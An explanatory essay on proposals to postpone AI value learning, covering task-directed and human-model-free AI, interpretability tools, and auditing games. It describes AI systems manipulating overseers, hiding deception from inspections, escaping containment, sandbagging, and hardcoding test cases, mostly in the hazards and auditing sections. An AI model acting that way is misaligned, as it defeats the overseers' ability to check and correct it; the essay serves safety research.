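# What postponing AI value learning is supposed to wait for

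## Why some researchers would postpone value learning

Value learning is a part of AI alignment research, the effort to make advanced AI systems produce good outcomes for people. A system that does value learning infers what people want from their behavior, statements or judgments, and acts on the result. For example, suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant for an appointment on Tuesday. Her calendar for the past year shows that she keeps moving her own lunch to spare colleagues an early start. The assistant infers that she doesn't want to inconvenience them, though she hasn't said so, and proposes a time that suits them. It bases this inference on evidence about one person, not on a programmed rule, and the inference may be wrong.

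The assistant also acts before it has finished learning, as value learners typically do. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* defines them as systems that try to predict human preferences and meanwhile act on their current understanding. A mistake about lunch does little harm, but alignment researchers worry about systems far more capable than people, which could act on a wrong guess with effects too large for anyone to undo.

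A few researchers have therefore considered postponing value learning. Developers would first build a powerful AI system with no representation of what people think or want, or only a very crude one, and use it for bounded technical tasks, such as working out how proteins fold or how to scan a brain. They would build systems that learn human values only later, with better instruments and a better theory. This proposal, postponement for short, has no standard statement. Its parts come from several people who wrote between about 2015 and 2021, some of whom argued for one part without committing themselves to the rest.

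### What a human model is, and why most methods need one

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. The term is central to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. One of their examples is a program that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a program captures people's approval, a proxy that usually, but not always, matches what they would want after reflection.

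Human models are common in alignment work because human values are hard to write down. An explicitly stated goal tends to leave out something people care about, so researchers instead have the system learn from people what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant name five lines of research with human modeling built into their basic setup. Value learning is one of them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI starts out unsure of its goal and learns it by interacting with a person who knows it. Recursive reward modeling has people rate a system's behavior, trains a second model to predict the ratings, and uses earlier systems to help people rate later ones. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Iterated distillation and amplification trains a system to imitate a person who has AI helpers. Without the person, each of these methods would lose its source of information about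 what counts as a good result, though Kumar and Garrabrant think some of the technical findings might still apply if an algorithm supplied the feedback.

They also list work that doesn't use human models: designs that let an operator interrupt a system safely, measures of a system's side effects, systems with clear formal specifications, systems that only answer questions, and containment methods. They observe that most of this work was theoretical, and they call for engineering work with concrete proposals and next steps, alongside the work on human models rather than in its place. They argue that a system without human models would be easier to audit independently and less able to manipulate people, but they say these reasons are not decisive.

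A system can be more or less free of human models. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them, and a request to design a city's transit network already describes its passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The leading general systems are now language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so developers would have to depart deliberately from that practice to build a general-purpose system without human models.

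### Where the proposal came from

The oldest part of the case for postponing value learning is the idea of giving AI tasks instead of values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed it around 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people at most tasks) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. A "Sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is instead an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. An order counts as limited if bounded effort can complete it and further effort would not improve the outcome in the system's own ranking. Without the second condition, a system told to cure a disease would have a reason to keep acquiring resources after finding a cure.

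Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a task-directed system might be easier to make safe. It can question its user before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its developers also have less to convey. An adequate description of "cure cancer", with no dead patients and no other side effects, is hard to give, but probably simpler than an adequate description of everything people value. He expected a modest gain, in which the problem might step down, in the page's words, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that the system gives its users unusual power for as long as they use it, which is a continuing temptation for whoever gives the orders.

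The restriction on modeling people comes from a companion page. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky described a task-performing AI that does not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Many of the difficulties he foresaw seemed to arise from an AI's advanced understanding of human minds or of other AI minds. An AI that understood only matter and technology might avoid them and still achieve something of great consequence. He sketched two ways to build one:

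- The AI detects when a modeling problem is turning into a problem about minds, and hands it over to a set of permitted, simple models.
- Developers use a system that does not improve itself and whose algorithms they know, and they shape it from the start to have little capacity for modeling people.

Human monitors could also approve each new subject before the system models it, but Yudkowsky noted that this would take a lot of vigilance if a new subject came up every second. He also conceded a larger drawback, which is that the restriction rules out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what its users mean, even when they are only giving it a task. A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness, and found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but would lose control once it thought about people.

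Researchers disagreed from the beginning about whether bounded tasks require less knowledge of people. In the discussion under the Arbital page on task-directed AGI, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, compared Yudkowsky's system with one that mostly predicts the instructions a person would give and only occasionally asks. He argued that insisting on real instructions adds little safety and has large drawbacks. He also saw little hope of formulating an order like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make a burrito while disturbing as little else as possible, and report any large effects it expected, without predicting what people would think about the long-run influence of AI burrito-making on society. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that a Sovereign is much harder to build than such a system. The case for postponement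 depends heavily on Yudkowsky being right. If Christiano was right, developers would need value learning even to get through the task stage.

The idea of a later stage, in which humanity takes up the question of values at leisure, has its clearest source in MIRI (2017), a fundraising post with a section on strategy. MIRI started from a good long-run future and reasoned backward to the present in eight numbered steps. In the order in which events would happen, and with neighboring steps joined, they run as follows:

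1. Leading researchers steer toward kinds of AI that are comparatively easy to understand and align.
2. A well-run project with a large lead over its rivals builds an aligned AGI that has no more capability than it needs. Its developers can give an account of what every part of the system is computing.
3. The system automates a small set of science and engineering tasks and so helps to produce a technology that ends the "acute risk period", the time in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
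4. A stable period follows. People use it to gain whatever knowledge and abilities they need to reach sound conclusions about the long-run future.
5. Humanity works out what that future should be and brings it about.

MIRI argued for this order because it considered haste dangerous. It held that there was "very little we can say with confidence" about which long-term outcomes are desirable. It expected that anyone who locked in an answer early would probably get both the goal and its execution wrong, and that people who made irreversible choices under strong time pressure would bring about a catastrophe. MIRI thought that if success comes, these steps are the most likely explanation, but it knew of no project that met MIRI's conditions. The steps do not mention human models, so they would allow the task-stage AGI to model its users in as much detail as the task required.

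Kumar and Garrabrant made the fuller case against human models two years later. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training scheme he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internals to check that it reasons only about those problems. He suggested that the profits and power from inventions such as nanotechnology might give the developers a decisive lead, which they could use to align more general AI. He also raised the objection that STEM AI would advance technology without advancing alignment.

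Garrabrant returned to the subject in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, of DeepMind, in 2021. He argued that people can build an AI that does scientific work without modeling humans, that such an AI might be enough to save the world, and that it might be substantially safer. He gave the second claim a small but non-negligible probability, and thought the combination likely enough to deserve much more attention than it was getting. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three claims. He would trust such a system if it were a little smarter than people, but feared that a vastly smarter one would seek resources, quickly learn about humans to get them, and turn against its makers. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. He said that human values have to get into the future at some point, and granted that the plan in a sense amounts to "punting the problem".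 Shah did not object to postponing the problem, but thought that other approaches, centered on human oversight, were far more likely to work.

MIRI's leaders later came to favor postponing technical alignment as a whole, not only value learning. According to a footnote quoted in the discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a longtime leader of the institute, believe that humanity should first enhance human cognition, for instance by uploading brains to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This plan does not rely on a task-performing AGI to buy the time. MIRI's own work has also shifted. In its 2025 fundraiser, it described alignment research publications as something donations had paid for in the past, and governance work and a book as more recent results.

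### Never, narrowly, or later

Three different policies go under the name of postponement, and they ask different things of developers.

One option is never to teach AI systems human values. Kumar and Garrabrant come closest to this position. They hoped that safety research could make highly capable systems safer without teaching them to model humans, and their essay does not propose adding values afterward. They think human modeling is worth doing very well or not at all, so developers should decide early in a design whether to include it. That advice fits badly with a plan to add human models to a finished system, and suggests that any later value learner should be a separate machine. But they also saw a problem with never adding values, because it is not obvious how a superb theorem prover or the ability to manufacture things atom by atom would lead to a future that people would want,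 even if everyone had access to the technology.

Another policy is to learn only modest preferences now. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, gives the standard account. An ambitious value learner learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. A narrow one learns the subgoals the person is currently pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. It does not adopt wildly different short-term goals because they would supposedly serve the person better in the long run.

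Christiano thought ambitious value learning was very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and in many of these cases there may be no single fact about what they want. The learner would also have to extend their preferences to unfamiliar matters like population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people. Narrow value learning seemed tractable to him, and he argued that it might achieve more than his colleagues supposed. A system could learn that its users want to remain in effective control of it, and use all its ingenuity to keep them in control. It could also help people avoid errors while they deliberate about what they value, and their conclusions could then serve as a better definition of their values.

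Narrow value learning postpones the question of what humans value overall, much as MIRI would, but it models people from the start. Yudkowsky also placed task-directed AGI on the narrow side of Christiano's distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning. Narrow learning is therefore compatible with MIRI's steps but not with a strict ban on human models. Someone who endorses "tasks first, values later" may have in mind either narrow learning or a system that avoids human models, and the two carry different risks.

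Strictly speaking, postponing value learning means waiting until some condition is met, but the sources are vague about that condition. MIRI would have the stable period last until people have "whatever capabilities and knowledge are required", but gives no way to tell when they have them. Garrabrant, in 2021, also did not say what would show that the time had come. A delay with no stated end is hard to distinguish from never doing it, and a developer in a hurry can always cut the delay short by declaring the tools good enough.

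### The four tools

Four kinds of progress could supply the missing condition:

- **Interpretability** comprises methods for finding out what a trained network represents and computes by examining its internals, and it could let developers see what a system has learned about people without relying on how it behaves.
- **Formal methods** are ways of stating precisely what a system must or must not do and proving mathematically that it complies.
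- **A better theory of values and agents** would explain what human values are and how a reasoning system pursues goals, and so tell developers what a value learner ought to be learning.
- **More capable human researchers**, with abilities raised by genetic, pharmacological or device-based means or by running emulated brains, might solve problems that defeat today's researchers.

This list is a reconstruction from several authors. No single text sets it out, and the support for its items is uneven.

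Of the things postponement might wait for, greater human ability has the most direct support. MIRI expected that decision-makers might develop better judgment, insight and reasoning skills during the stable period, and Soares and Yudkowsky have since put human enhancement ahead of everything else. Hubinger mentioned that STEM AI might benefit alignment by helping to build a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. Garrabrant brought up brain scanning for a similar purpose in the conversation with Shah.

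MIRI also came close to naming better theory as something to wait for. Its other example of work for the stable period was a solution to the full alignment problem for AGI that acts autonomously. Its theoretical research at the time covered decision theory, how a system models a world that contains the system itself, how to control goal-seeking processes that arise inside a system, and "robust delegation", or how to hand tasks to another agent that one can trust. MIRI treated value learning as part of robust delegation. In his Arbital essay, Christiano could not see how to solve ambitious value learning even with unlimited computing power, which implies that faster machines would not be enough without better theory.

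Many of these authors advocate interpretability, but they want it well before value learning starts. MIRI called for a "white-boxed" understanding of the first AGI while developers are still building it. Hubinger's inspection tools are meant to keep a STEM system focused on science. Garrabrant guessed that 20 years of serious effort might enable people to tell a machine that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He had no hope that they could tell a machine that models people in order to manipulate them from one that models them legitimately, a distinction that a value learner would require. Developers would thus need a good deal of interpretability before the waiting begins, and more before it could end. The second requirement is an inference, since none of these authors states it as a condition for starting value learning.

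Formal methods have the least support as something to wait for. The nearest thing to a mention is in Kumar and Garrabrant's list of approaches that avoid human models, which includes systems with clear formal specifications. They did not suggest that value learning should wait for better proofs.

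## What each tool would have to do

A tool is worth waiting for if it would reduce some danger that human models bring. Kumar and Garrabrant describe six such dangers in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Human judgment becomes a less independent check on the system's work. Developers may encode human values wrongly, the system may manipulate people, and outsiders may threaten the things the system values. Its models of people may be beings that can suffer, and parts of it may become unintended agents. Interpretability is relevant to four of these dangers, and two of the six have no real remedy among the four tools.

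### Auditing a system that knows its auditor

The main example in *Thoughts on Human Models* is an AI system that designs the mass transit network of a new city. The developers are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about an imaginary city, then on data about stranger ones. Its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should go ahead with the real city depends on whether the system models people.

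A system that models people has learned something about how they judge results, so its designs will partly be good transit networks and partly be things that people tend to approve of. The developers can't separate the two because they have only their own approval to judge by. A design that looks good to them is better evidence of a good design if the system knows about trains and streets but not about people. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score is a fair measure of what she knows if she has studied the material, but if she has studied past exams instead, it measures her skill at passing, and the higher it is, the less a teacher can infer from it about her knowledge.

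They give no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose half of a system's possible designs are good, and good ones look good to the judges 90 percent of the time. If the system does not model people, bad designs look good only by accident, say 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 designs, the judges approve 450 good ones and 50 bad ones, so an approved design is good with probability 0.90. Now suppose the system has learned what pleases the judges, and 60 percent of its bad designs look good. The judges still approve 450 good designs but also 300 bad ones, so that probability falls to 0.60. They now approve 750 designs instead of 500, so the system seems to them to have improved.

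An interpretability check could make up for most of this loss. Suppose the developers inspect the system's internals while it works, and the inspection clears 90 percent of good designs and 20 percent of bad ones. Of the 750 designs that the judges approved, it clears 405 good ones and 60 bad ones, so a design that passes both checks is good with probability 0.87. This assumes that the inspection's errors are unrelated to how good a design looks. If the bad designs it clears are all ones that looked good to the judges, it clears 100 of those 300, and the probability falls to 0.80. The system may also have learned to satisfy the inspection, for instance because the developers used the inspection's results to train it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger 2020) raises this risk for several training schemes. In the worst case, the inspection clears good-looking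 bad designs as often as good ones, and the probability is 0.60, the same as without the inspection.

The answer also depends on how common good designs are. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a bad design that looks good may be easier to create than a good one. The last column of the table shows the results when only one design in ten is good.

| Bad designs that look good | Interpretability check | Chance that an approved design is good, if half of all designs are good | The same, if one in ten is good |
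|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 60% | None | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 60% | Clears 20% of bad designs, regardless of looks | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 60% | Clears 20% of bad designs, all of them good-looking | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 60% | Clears 90% of good-looking bad designs | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The same arithmetic determines how accurate the inspection has to be. To bring the probability back to 0.90, it can clear at most 15 percent of the bad designs that fooled the judges if half of all designs are good, and fewer than 2 percent if one in ten is good. Its error rate has to be measured on bad designs that have already passed human judgment, not averaged over all bad designs.

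Formal methods could also help with this problem. The developers might require a proof that every district lies within ten minutes of a stop and that no junction exceeds its capacity. A proof checker has no preferences for the system to learn. But a proof covers only what the developers thought to specify, so a design can meet every stated requirement and still be bad. More capable researchers would judge designs better. If they halved the share of bad designs that look good, from 60 to 30 percent, the probability that a design that looks good is good would rise from 0.60 to 0.75. But the system can learn about these researchers too, so their judgment would be no more independent of it than anyone else's. A better theory of values would help little with a transit audit, though it would matter if the system were designing a value learner.

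Avoiding human models does not make the audit fully independent either. Developers who reject a flawed design will debug the system and try again. Some changes will remove the flaw, but others will only hide it, so the process drifts toward designs that get past the judges. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people reject something, whereas a system with human models can optimize for approval throughout its search. In the example, if rounds of debugging raised the share of bad designs that look good from 10 to 20 percent, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.82.

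### Wrongly encoded values and manipulation

Some other hazards start from ordinary mistakes. Developers with a finished theory of safe AI might still implement it badly, and Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a faulty system can do more harm if it knows what people want. Their toy example is a flipped sign. Suppose a bug makes a system pursue some goal without limit. This would be bad even if the goal were solving puzzles, but it would be worse if the goal were human preferences with the sign reversed, because the system would then work toward whatever people least want.

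They also suggest a standard for what would be good enough. Developers may end up with a slightly different system from the one they meant to build, so they should want every design close to the intended one to be safe. This is demanding for a value learner, since a sign error is a tiny change to a program. The program can still contain mistakes, as long as no small mistake leads to catastrophe.

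Three of the tools would each catch a different kind of mistake here:

- **Theory** has to state what goal a value learner should have. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) mentions the MIRI researcher Abram Demski's work on "stable pointers to value" as a central requirement. Roughly, the system's goal must keep referring to what people value, even as the system changes its picture of the world.
- **Formal verification** could then prove that the program implements the stated goal, including its sign.
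- **Interpretability** has to cover whatever the system learned in training, because nobody wrote that part and a trained network does not contain its goal as a readable line of code.

More capable researchers would make fewer mistakes of every kind, but it is hard to name a kind they would eliminate. MIRI (2017) said the developers of a first AGI should be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their account of why the system is safe and effective. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up, adds that a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out to be much smarter than its makers intended.

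Manipulation is harder to catch. A system can more easily break out of a secure computer, hide what it is doing or persuade its overseers if it can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system with accurate models of people is only a small design change away from one that uses those models for manipulation. Interpretability is the obvious tool, since developers could look inside the system for reasoning about how to influence them. But a value learner reasons about people all the time, so an alarm that goes off whenever it does would be useless. The developers need to distinguish predictions the system makes to serve someone from those it makes to steer them. In 2021, Garrabrant had no hope that anyone could do this by inspection.

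Someone would first have to define legitimate influence, which is a theoretical task. Suppose the scheduling assistant has learned that its user tends to accept the first time on a list. If it lists the time that suits her colleagues first, it may be sparing her effort, or it may be steering her toward the outcome it favors. Its representation of her could be exactly the same in both cases, so the developers would need a worked-out definition to know what to look for.

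The tool would also have to work on a system that is trying to defeat it. Hubinger thought that inspecting a finished model could plausibly catch one that had simply learned the wrong goal, so developers could discard it and start again. He doubted that the same inspection would catch a model that was actively deceiving them. Developers could make the inspection part of training to prevent deception before it starts, but, as in the transit example, they may end up with a model whose internals merely satisfy the inspection. He suggested looking instead for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a person would have written, without considering what the output will cause. Hubinger hoped that myopia rules out deception and is much easier to confirm than honesty, in which case checking for it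 would be enough.

### Threats, simulated minds and unexpected agents

If an AI system accurately represents what people value, and cares about it, someone who wants to manipulate the system can threaten to do what people would most hate. Kumar and Garrabrant class this as a failure of security. None of the listed tools fixes it. Verified software would leave an intruder fewer ways in, and a theory of agents might show when to refuse a demand, but neither stops anyone from making the threat. Progress with the other tools could even make this hazard slightly worse, because it arises when developers have encoded human values correctly. A system without human models is less exposed to threats of this kind.

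The list also has no remedy for the mistreatment of simulated minds, which Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally, and a system that compares thousands of plans might create and discard a great many such models. In the Arbital article on behaviorist genies, Yudkowsky proposes a "nonperson predicate" as a safeguard, a test that certifies that a given computation is not a person. He says the test must cover every hypothesis the system might entertain and have no loopholes. It must also let through enough harmless computations for the system to do its work, since a test that rejected everything would meet the first two conditions but be useless.

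Interpretability might show what a computation represents without showing whether it feels anything. The theory on the list covers what people value and how agents pursue goals, but a nonperson predicate needs a theory of which computations matter morally. Whole-brain emulation is one way to get more capable researchers, but it also risks mind crime, so anyone who takes that risk seriously has to ask about an emulation's own welfare before running it.

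Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system that predicts people to be more prone to developing unexpected agent-like parts, because people are agents. To predict what a planner will do, a system may search through many possible predictors, and some of these may themselves be planners with aims nobody chose. But Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only a little to this risk. If so, postponing value learning barely reduces it, and even a system confined to physics would need some protection against it.

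This is the problem behind MIRI's theoretical work on goal-seeking processes that arise inside a system. The theory was new in 2017, when, according to *2017 in review*, taking up the problem was one of the more significant changes in MIRI's research. Interpretability could help by detecting such processes if someone can define what to detect. Hubinger was unsure whether anyone can clearly separate modeling from goal-seeking. A world model that can work out an agent's best action probably contains a search for good actions. A detector would have to work before the unintended agent became capable of hiding.

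### What has to exist before the waiting starts

Developers need some of the tools before the waiting period begins. Hubinger's STEM AI depends on inspection tools to keep it to its permitted subjects. Training it only on science and mathematics "isn't quite sufficient", because a model that keeps to its subject might still create other models that don't. For example, a system that writes software for a laboratory could write a learning program that picks up whatever is in the laboratory's data, including facts about the staff. Hubinger suggested that developers could either prevent any goal-seeking process from arising inside the model or make sure that every such process is myopic. He left open which is right, and both require some of the theory that developers were supposed to work out during the waiting period.

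Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would require still more. According to the Arbital article, it would need most of the general problem of safe task-performing AI to be solved already, including corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. It would also need a reliable way to tell whenever the system was trying to model a human or something else that people partly affect. That covers a lot, since people affect traffic, steel prices and the spread of a virus.

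In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) considered how to keep an AI from modeling one particular part of reality, and reported that nobody had yet investigated how to make such an exclusion last. This is hard because facts are connected. If developers want an AI to predict everything except what is in someone's basement, it may still develop something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job, because it needs one to predict the rest of the house. His other example is a mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime. She would have to avoid adding up its digits, a quick test for divisibility by three, and it isn't clear what she should do if someone asked her to multiply 3 by 111. Yudkowsky did allow that a practical exclusion could be looser, as long as it serves the developers' purpose. For example, it may be enough for the system to know too little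 about people to manipulate them, even if it still knows something about them and the exclusion makes its other predictions a bit worse.

Developers also need specification early. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that without human models, someone has to translate useful tasks into precisely stated ones that do not refer to people, and that only humans, or other systems without human models, may do this. Developers therefore need part of each of three tools before they can start postponing value learning.

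| Tool | Needed before a human-model-free system runs | Needed before value learning starts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Tell reasoning about the permitted subject from reasoning about people | Tell serving people from steering them, and find out which goal the system has learned |
| Formal methods | State useful tasks without referring to people | Prove that the value learner implements its stated goal |
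| Theory of values and agents | Define what counts as a human model and as an unintended agent | Establish what a value learner should be learning |
| More capable researchers | Nothing | Judge designs that would fool today's researchers |

The right-hand column is largely an inference from the hazards. Only greater human ability can arrive entirely after the start.

MIRI's steps require even more work before the first AGI is built. MIRI wanted the developers to understand that AGI fully and to change it only in ways that preserve their understanding. It expected that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned after the fact without delays of several years. On that view, a developer who builds an AGI first and hopes to understand it during the wait has already lost much of the time the wait was meant to provide.

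### Whether one tool can replace another

In audits, the tools can partly substitute for one another. Each check whose errors are independent of the others' multiplies the odds that an approved design is good. In the transit example, one inspection raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.87, and a second, equally good inspection with independent errors would raise it to 0.97. Developers with mediocre interpretability tools could therefore compensate with proofs about part of the design or with better judges. Independence is the hard part, since two inspections that rely on the same method will probably miss the same bad designs.

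For wrongly encoded values, one tool is much less able to make up for another's failure. Three steps all have to succeed: stating the right goal, checking that the program implements it, and finding out what training added. Even a flawless proof that the program implements its goal gives no protection if the goal is wrong. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success and failures were independent, all three would succeed about 73 percent of the time. Perfecting one step would raise that only to 81 percent.

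More capable researchers are the only candidate for a general substitute, because they might develop the other tools. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. It also argues that researchers have no body of known right answers for training an AI to do alignment work in particular, and no way to check whether an AI's alignment proposal is safe or effective. Handing the problem to smarter humans is meant to avoid these difficulties.

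Human enhancement helps only if the enhanced people can be trusted. The essay *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) disputes that they can be. It describes highly enhanced people as in effect a successor species, and argues that ensuring their good intentions looks harder than doing the same for AI. Ordinary people would also face the audit problem again, because a highly enhanced researcher would have grown up among them and would know what they find convincing. Enhanced researchers might develop better interpretability tools sooner, but even the best of them would still need some way to look inside a trained network.

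### When the waiting would end

Hubinger did not say how the makers of a STEM AI would know that they had aligned other systems. MIRI's stable period has no measurable end either, since it lasts until people can reach "robustly good conclusions" about the long-run future.

It would be unfair to read too much into the omission. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that MIRI's numbered steps were never a plan for MIRI to carry out. When a reader asked for the further explanation MIRI had promised, the reply was that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had failed several times to put its thoughts in a form it was comfortable publishing. The reply also gave two of the conditions for a project that builds the first AGI. The project's whole command structure must understand the danger, and non-technical leaders must not interfere if technical leaders decide to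 delete the code or abandon the project. The project must also be committed to the common good, with enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good. These conditions apply at the start of MIRI's sequence, before there is any stable period to end.

The audit arithmetic suggests what a measurable condition could look like. Developers would decide how sure they need to be that a value learner is good before they let it act, then require a check strict enough to make them that sure. If half of the candidates are good and 60 percent of the bad ones look good, a developer who wants to be 99 percent sure needs a check that clears at most about 1.4 percent of the bad candidates that look good, while still clearing 90 percent of the good ones. Nobody knows what the real share of good candidates would be. The check's error rate is easier to study, but this requires systems that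 look good and that the experimenters know are bad. In practice, the experimenters have to build in the flaws themselves.

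## Controlled tests of interpretability

Researchers measure how often an inspection misses a flaw by training a language model to misbehave in a particular way, then asking investigators who don't know the flaw to find it. Several groups have run these tests, called auditing games, since 2025. Interpretability tools have sometimes helped, but methods that require fewer resources have usually helped more, and the tools have mostly done worse when researchers made the flaws more realistic.

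### How the methods work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A fixed final step turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token that could come next. Interpretability methods try to determine what the activations between the input and this final step represent.

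The simplest method is a probe. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labeled, such as secure and insecure computer code, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and flags the code if the sum passes a threshold. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company Anthropic, gives two reasons to monitor a model's activations: they correspond to the model's reasoning, and they would be hard for it to control. But developers often lack real examples of the behavior they fear, so they have to train the probe on artificial ones, and it may then fail on behavior the model produces on its own.

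Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without deciding in advance what to look for. They train this second network to reconstruct each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Because only a few features can be active at once, each should ideally respond to one recognizable subject. Another language model then writes a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it.

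Attribution graphs add the connections between features. Researchers estimate how much each feature active on a prompt contributes to later features and to the answer, drop the small contributions, and draw the rest as a diagram from prompt to answer. Each graph covers only one prompt and can be no better than the features in it. None of the tool comparisons below included attribution graphs.

Some newer tools translate activations into words. The logit lens takes the activations of a middle layer and applies the network's final step to them directly, as if no layers remained. This gives nonsense in early layers, which encode information differently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to one layer's activations would change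 the last layer's activations, at the same token and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer. If h stands for the activations and W for the final step, the lens computes

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into probabilities. The top-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, dispose the model to say now or later. Two other tools are themselves language models. An activation oracle answers questions about activations in plain English, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of them.

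A network may represent something without using it, so researchers also intervene. While the model runs, they can add a pattern of activations that represents a concept (steering) or remove that pattern (ablation). If the model's behavior changes, the pattern probably contributed to it.

### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, have certain fixed biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to seek approval by catering to these biases, and to conceal that it did. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that led to it, but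 the teams used several techniques, so the game does not show how much interpretability added.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a second game, which Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025 with models that deliberately underperform on tests of ability. Auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify them. Human auditors can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* instead uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the same audit many times with different tools.

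The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, agreement with users who are wrong, or a preference for Russia's interests. The researchers trained half the models on documents describing the behavior and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behavior when asked, either by having them imitate answers that didn't reveal it or by a stricter method that also penalized revealing it. The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

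With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Success rose most, to 58.0 percent, when the agent also had a tool that uses a helper AI to write many opening texts, which the target model continues outside the usual chat format. This is not an interpretability tool. The effect of the five interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the behavior got into the model | Training against confession | Change in success with an interpretability tool |
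|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalty | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Imitation and penalty | −3.8 points |

A tool can make an auditor worse by wasting its time. When the agent steered a model toward honesty, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent investigated those. Its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. At other times the agent couldn't use the evidence it had. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow this gap between finding evidence and using it. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, which was never a frontier model,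 so the benchmark probably understates what a strong auditor could do with the same tools.

The tools did have some successes, such as with a model that argues against AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behavior in 15 runs with two of the methods that need no access to the model's internals.

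Even with the best tool, the agent missed the planted behavior in 42 percent of runs. The developer in the earlier example, who wanted to be 99 percent sure of a value learner, could accept a check that misses about 1.4 percent of the bad candidates that look good. The gap is very wide, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Naming a flaw is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and because every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behavior, the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would reject a sound model.

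### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders looked promising after the first auditing game, but did much worse when researchers compared them with simple alternatives. At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether they help detect harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differ from those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which need far less compute. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and related work. Rohin Shah, who had debated human models with Garrabrant in 2021, was a member of the team.

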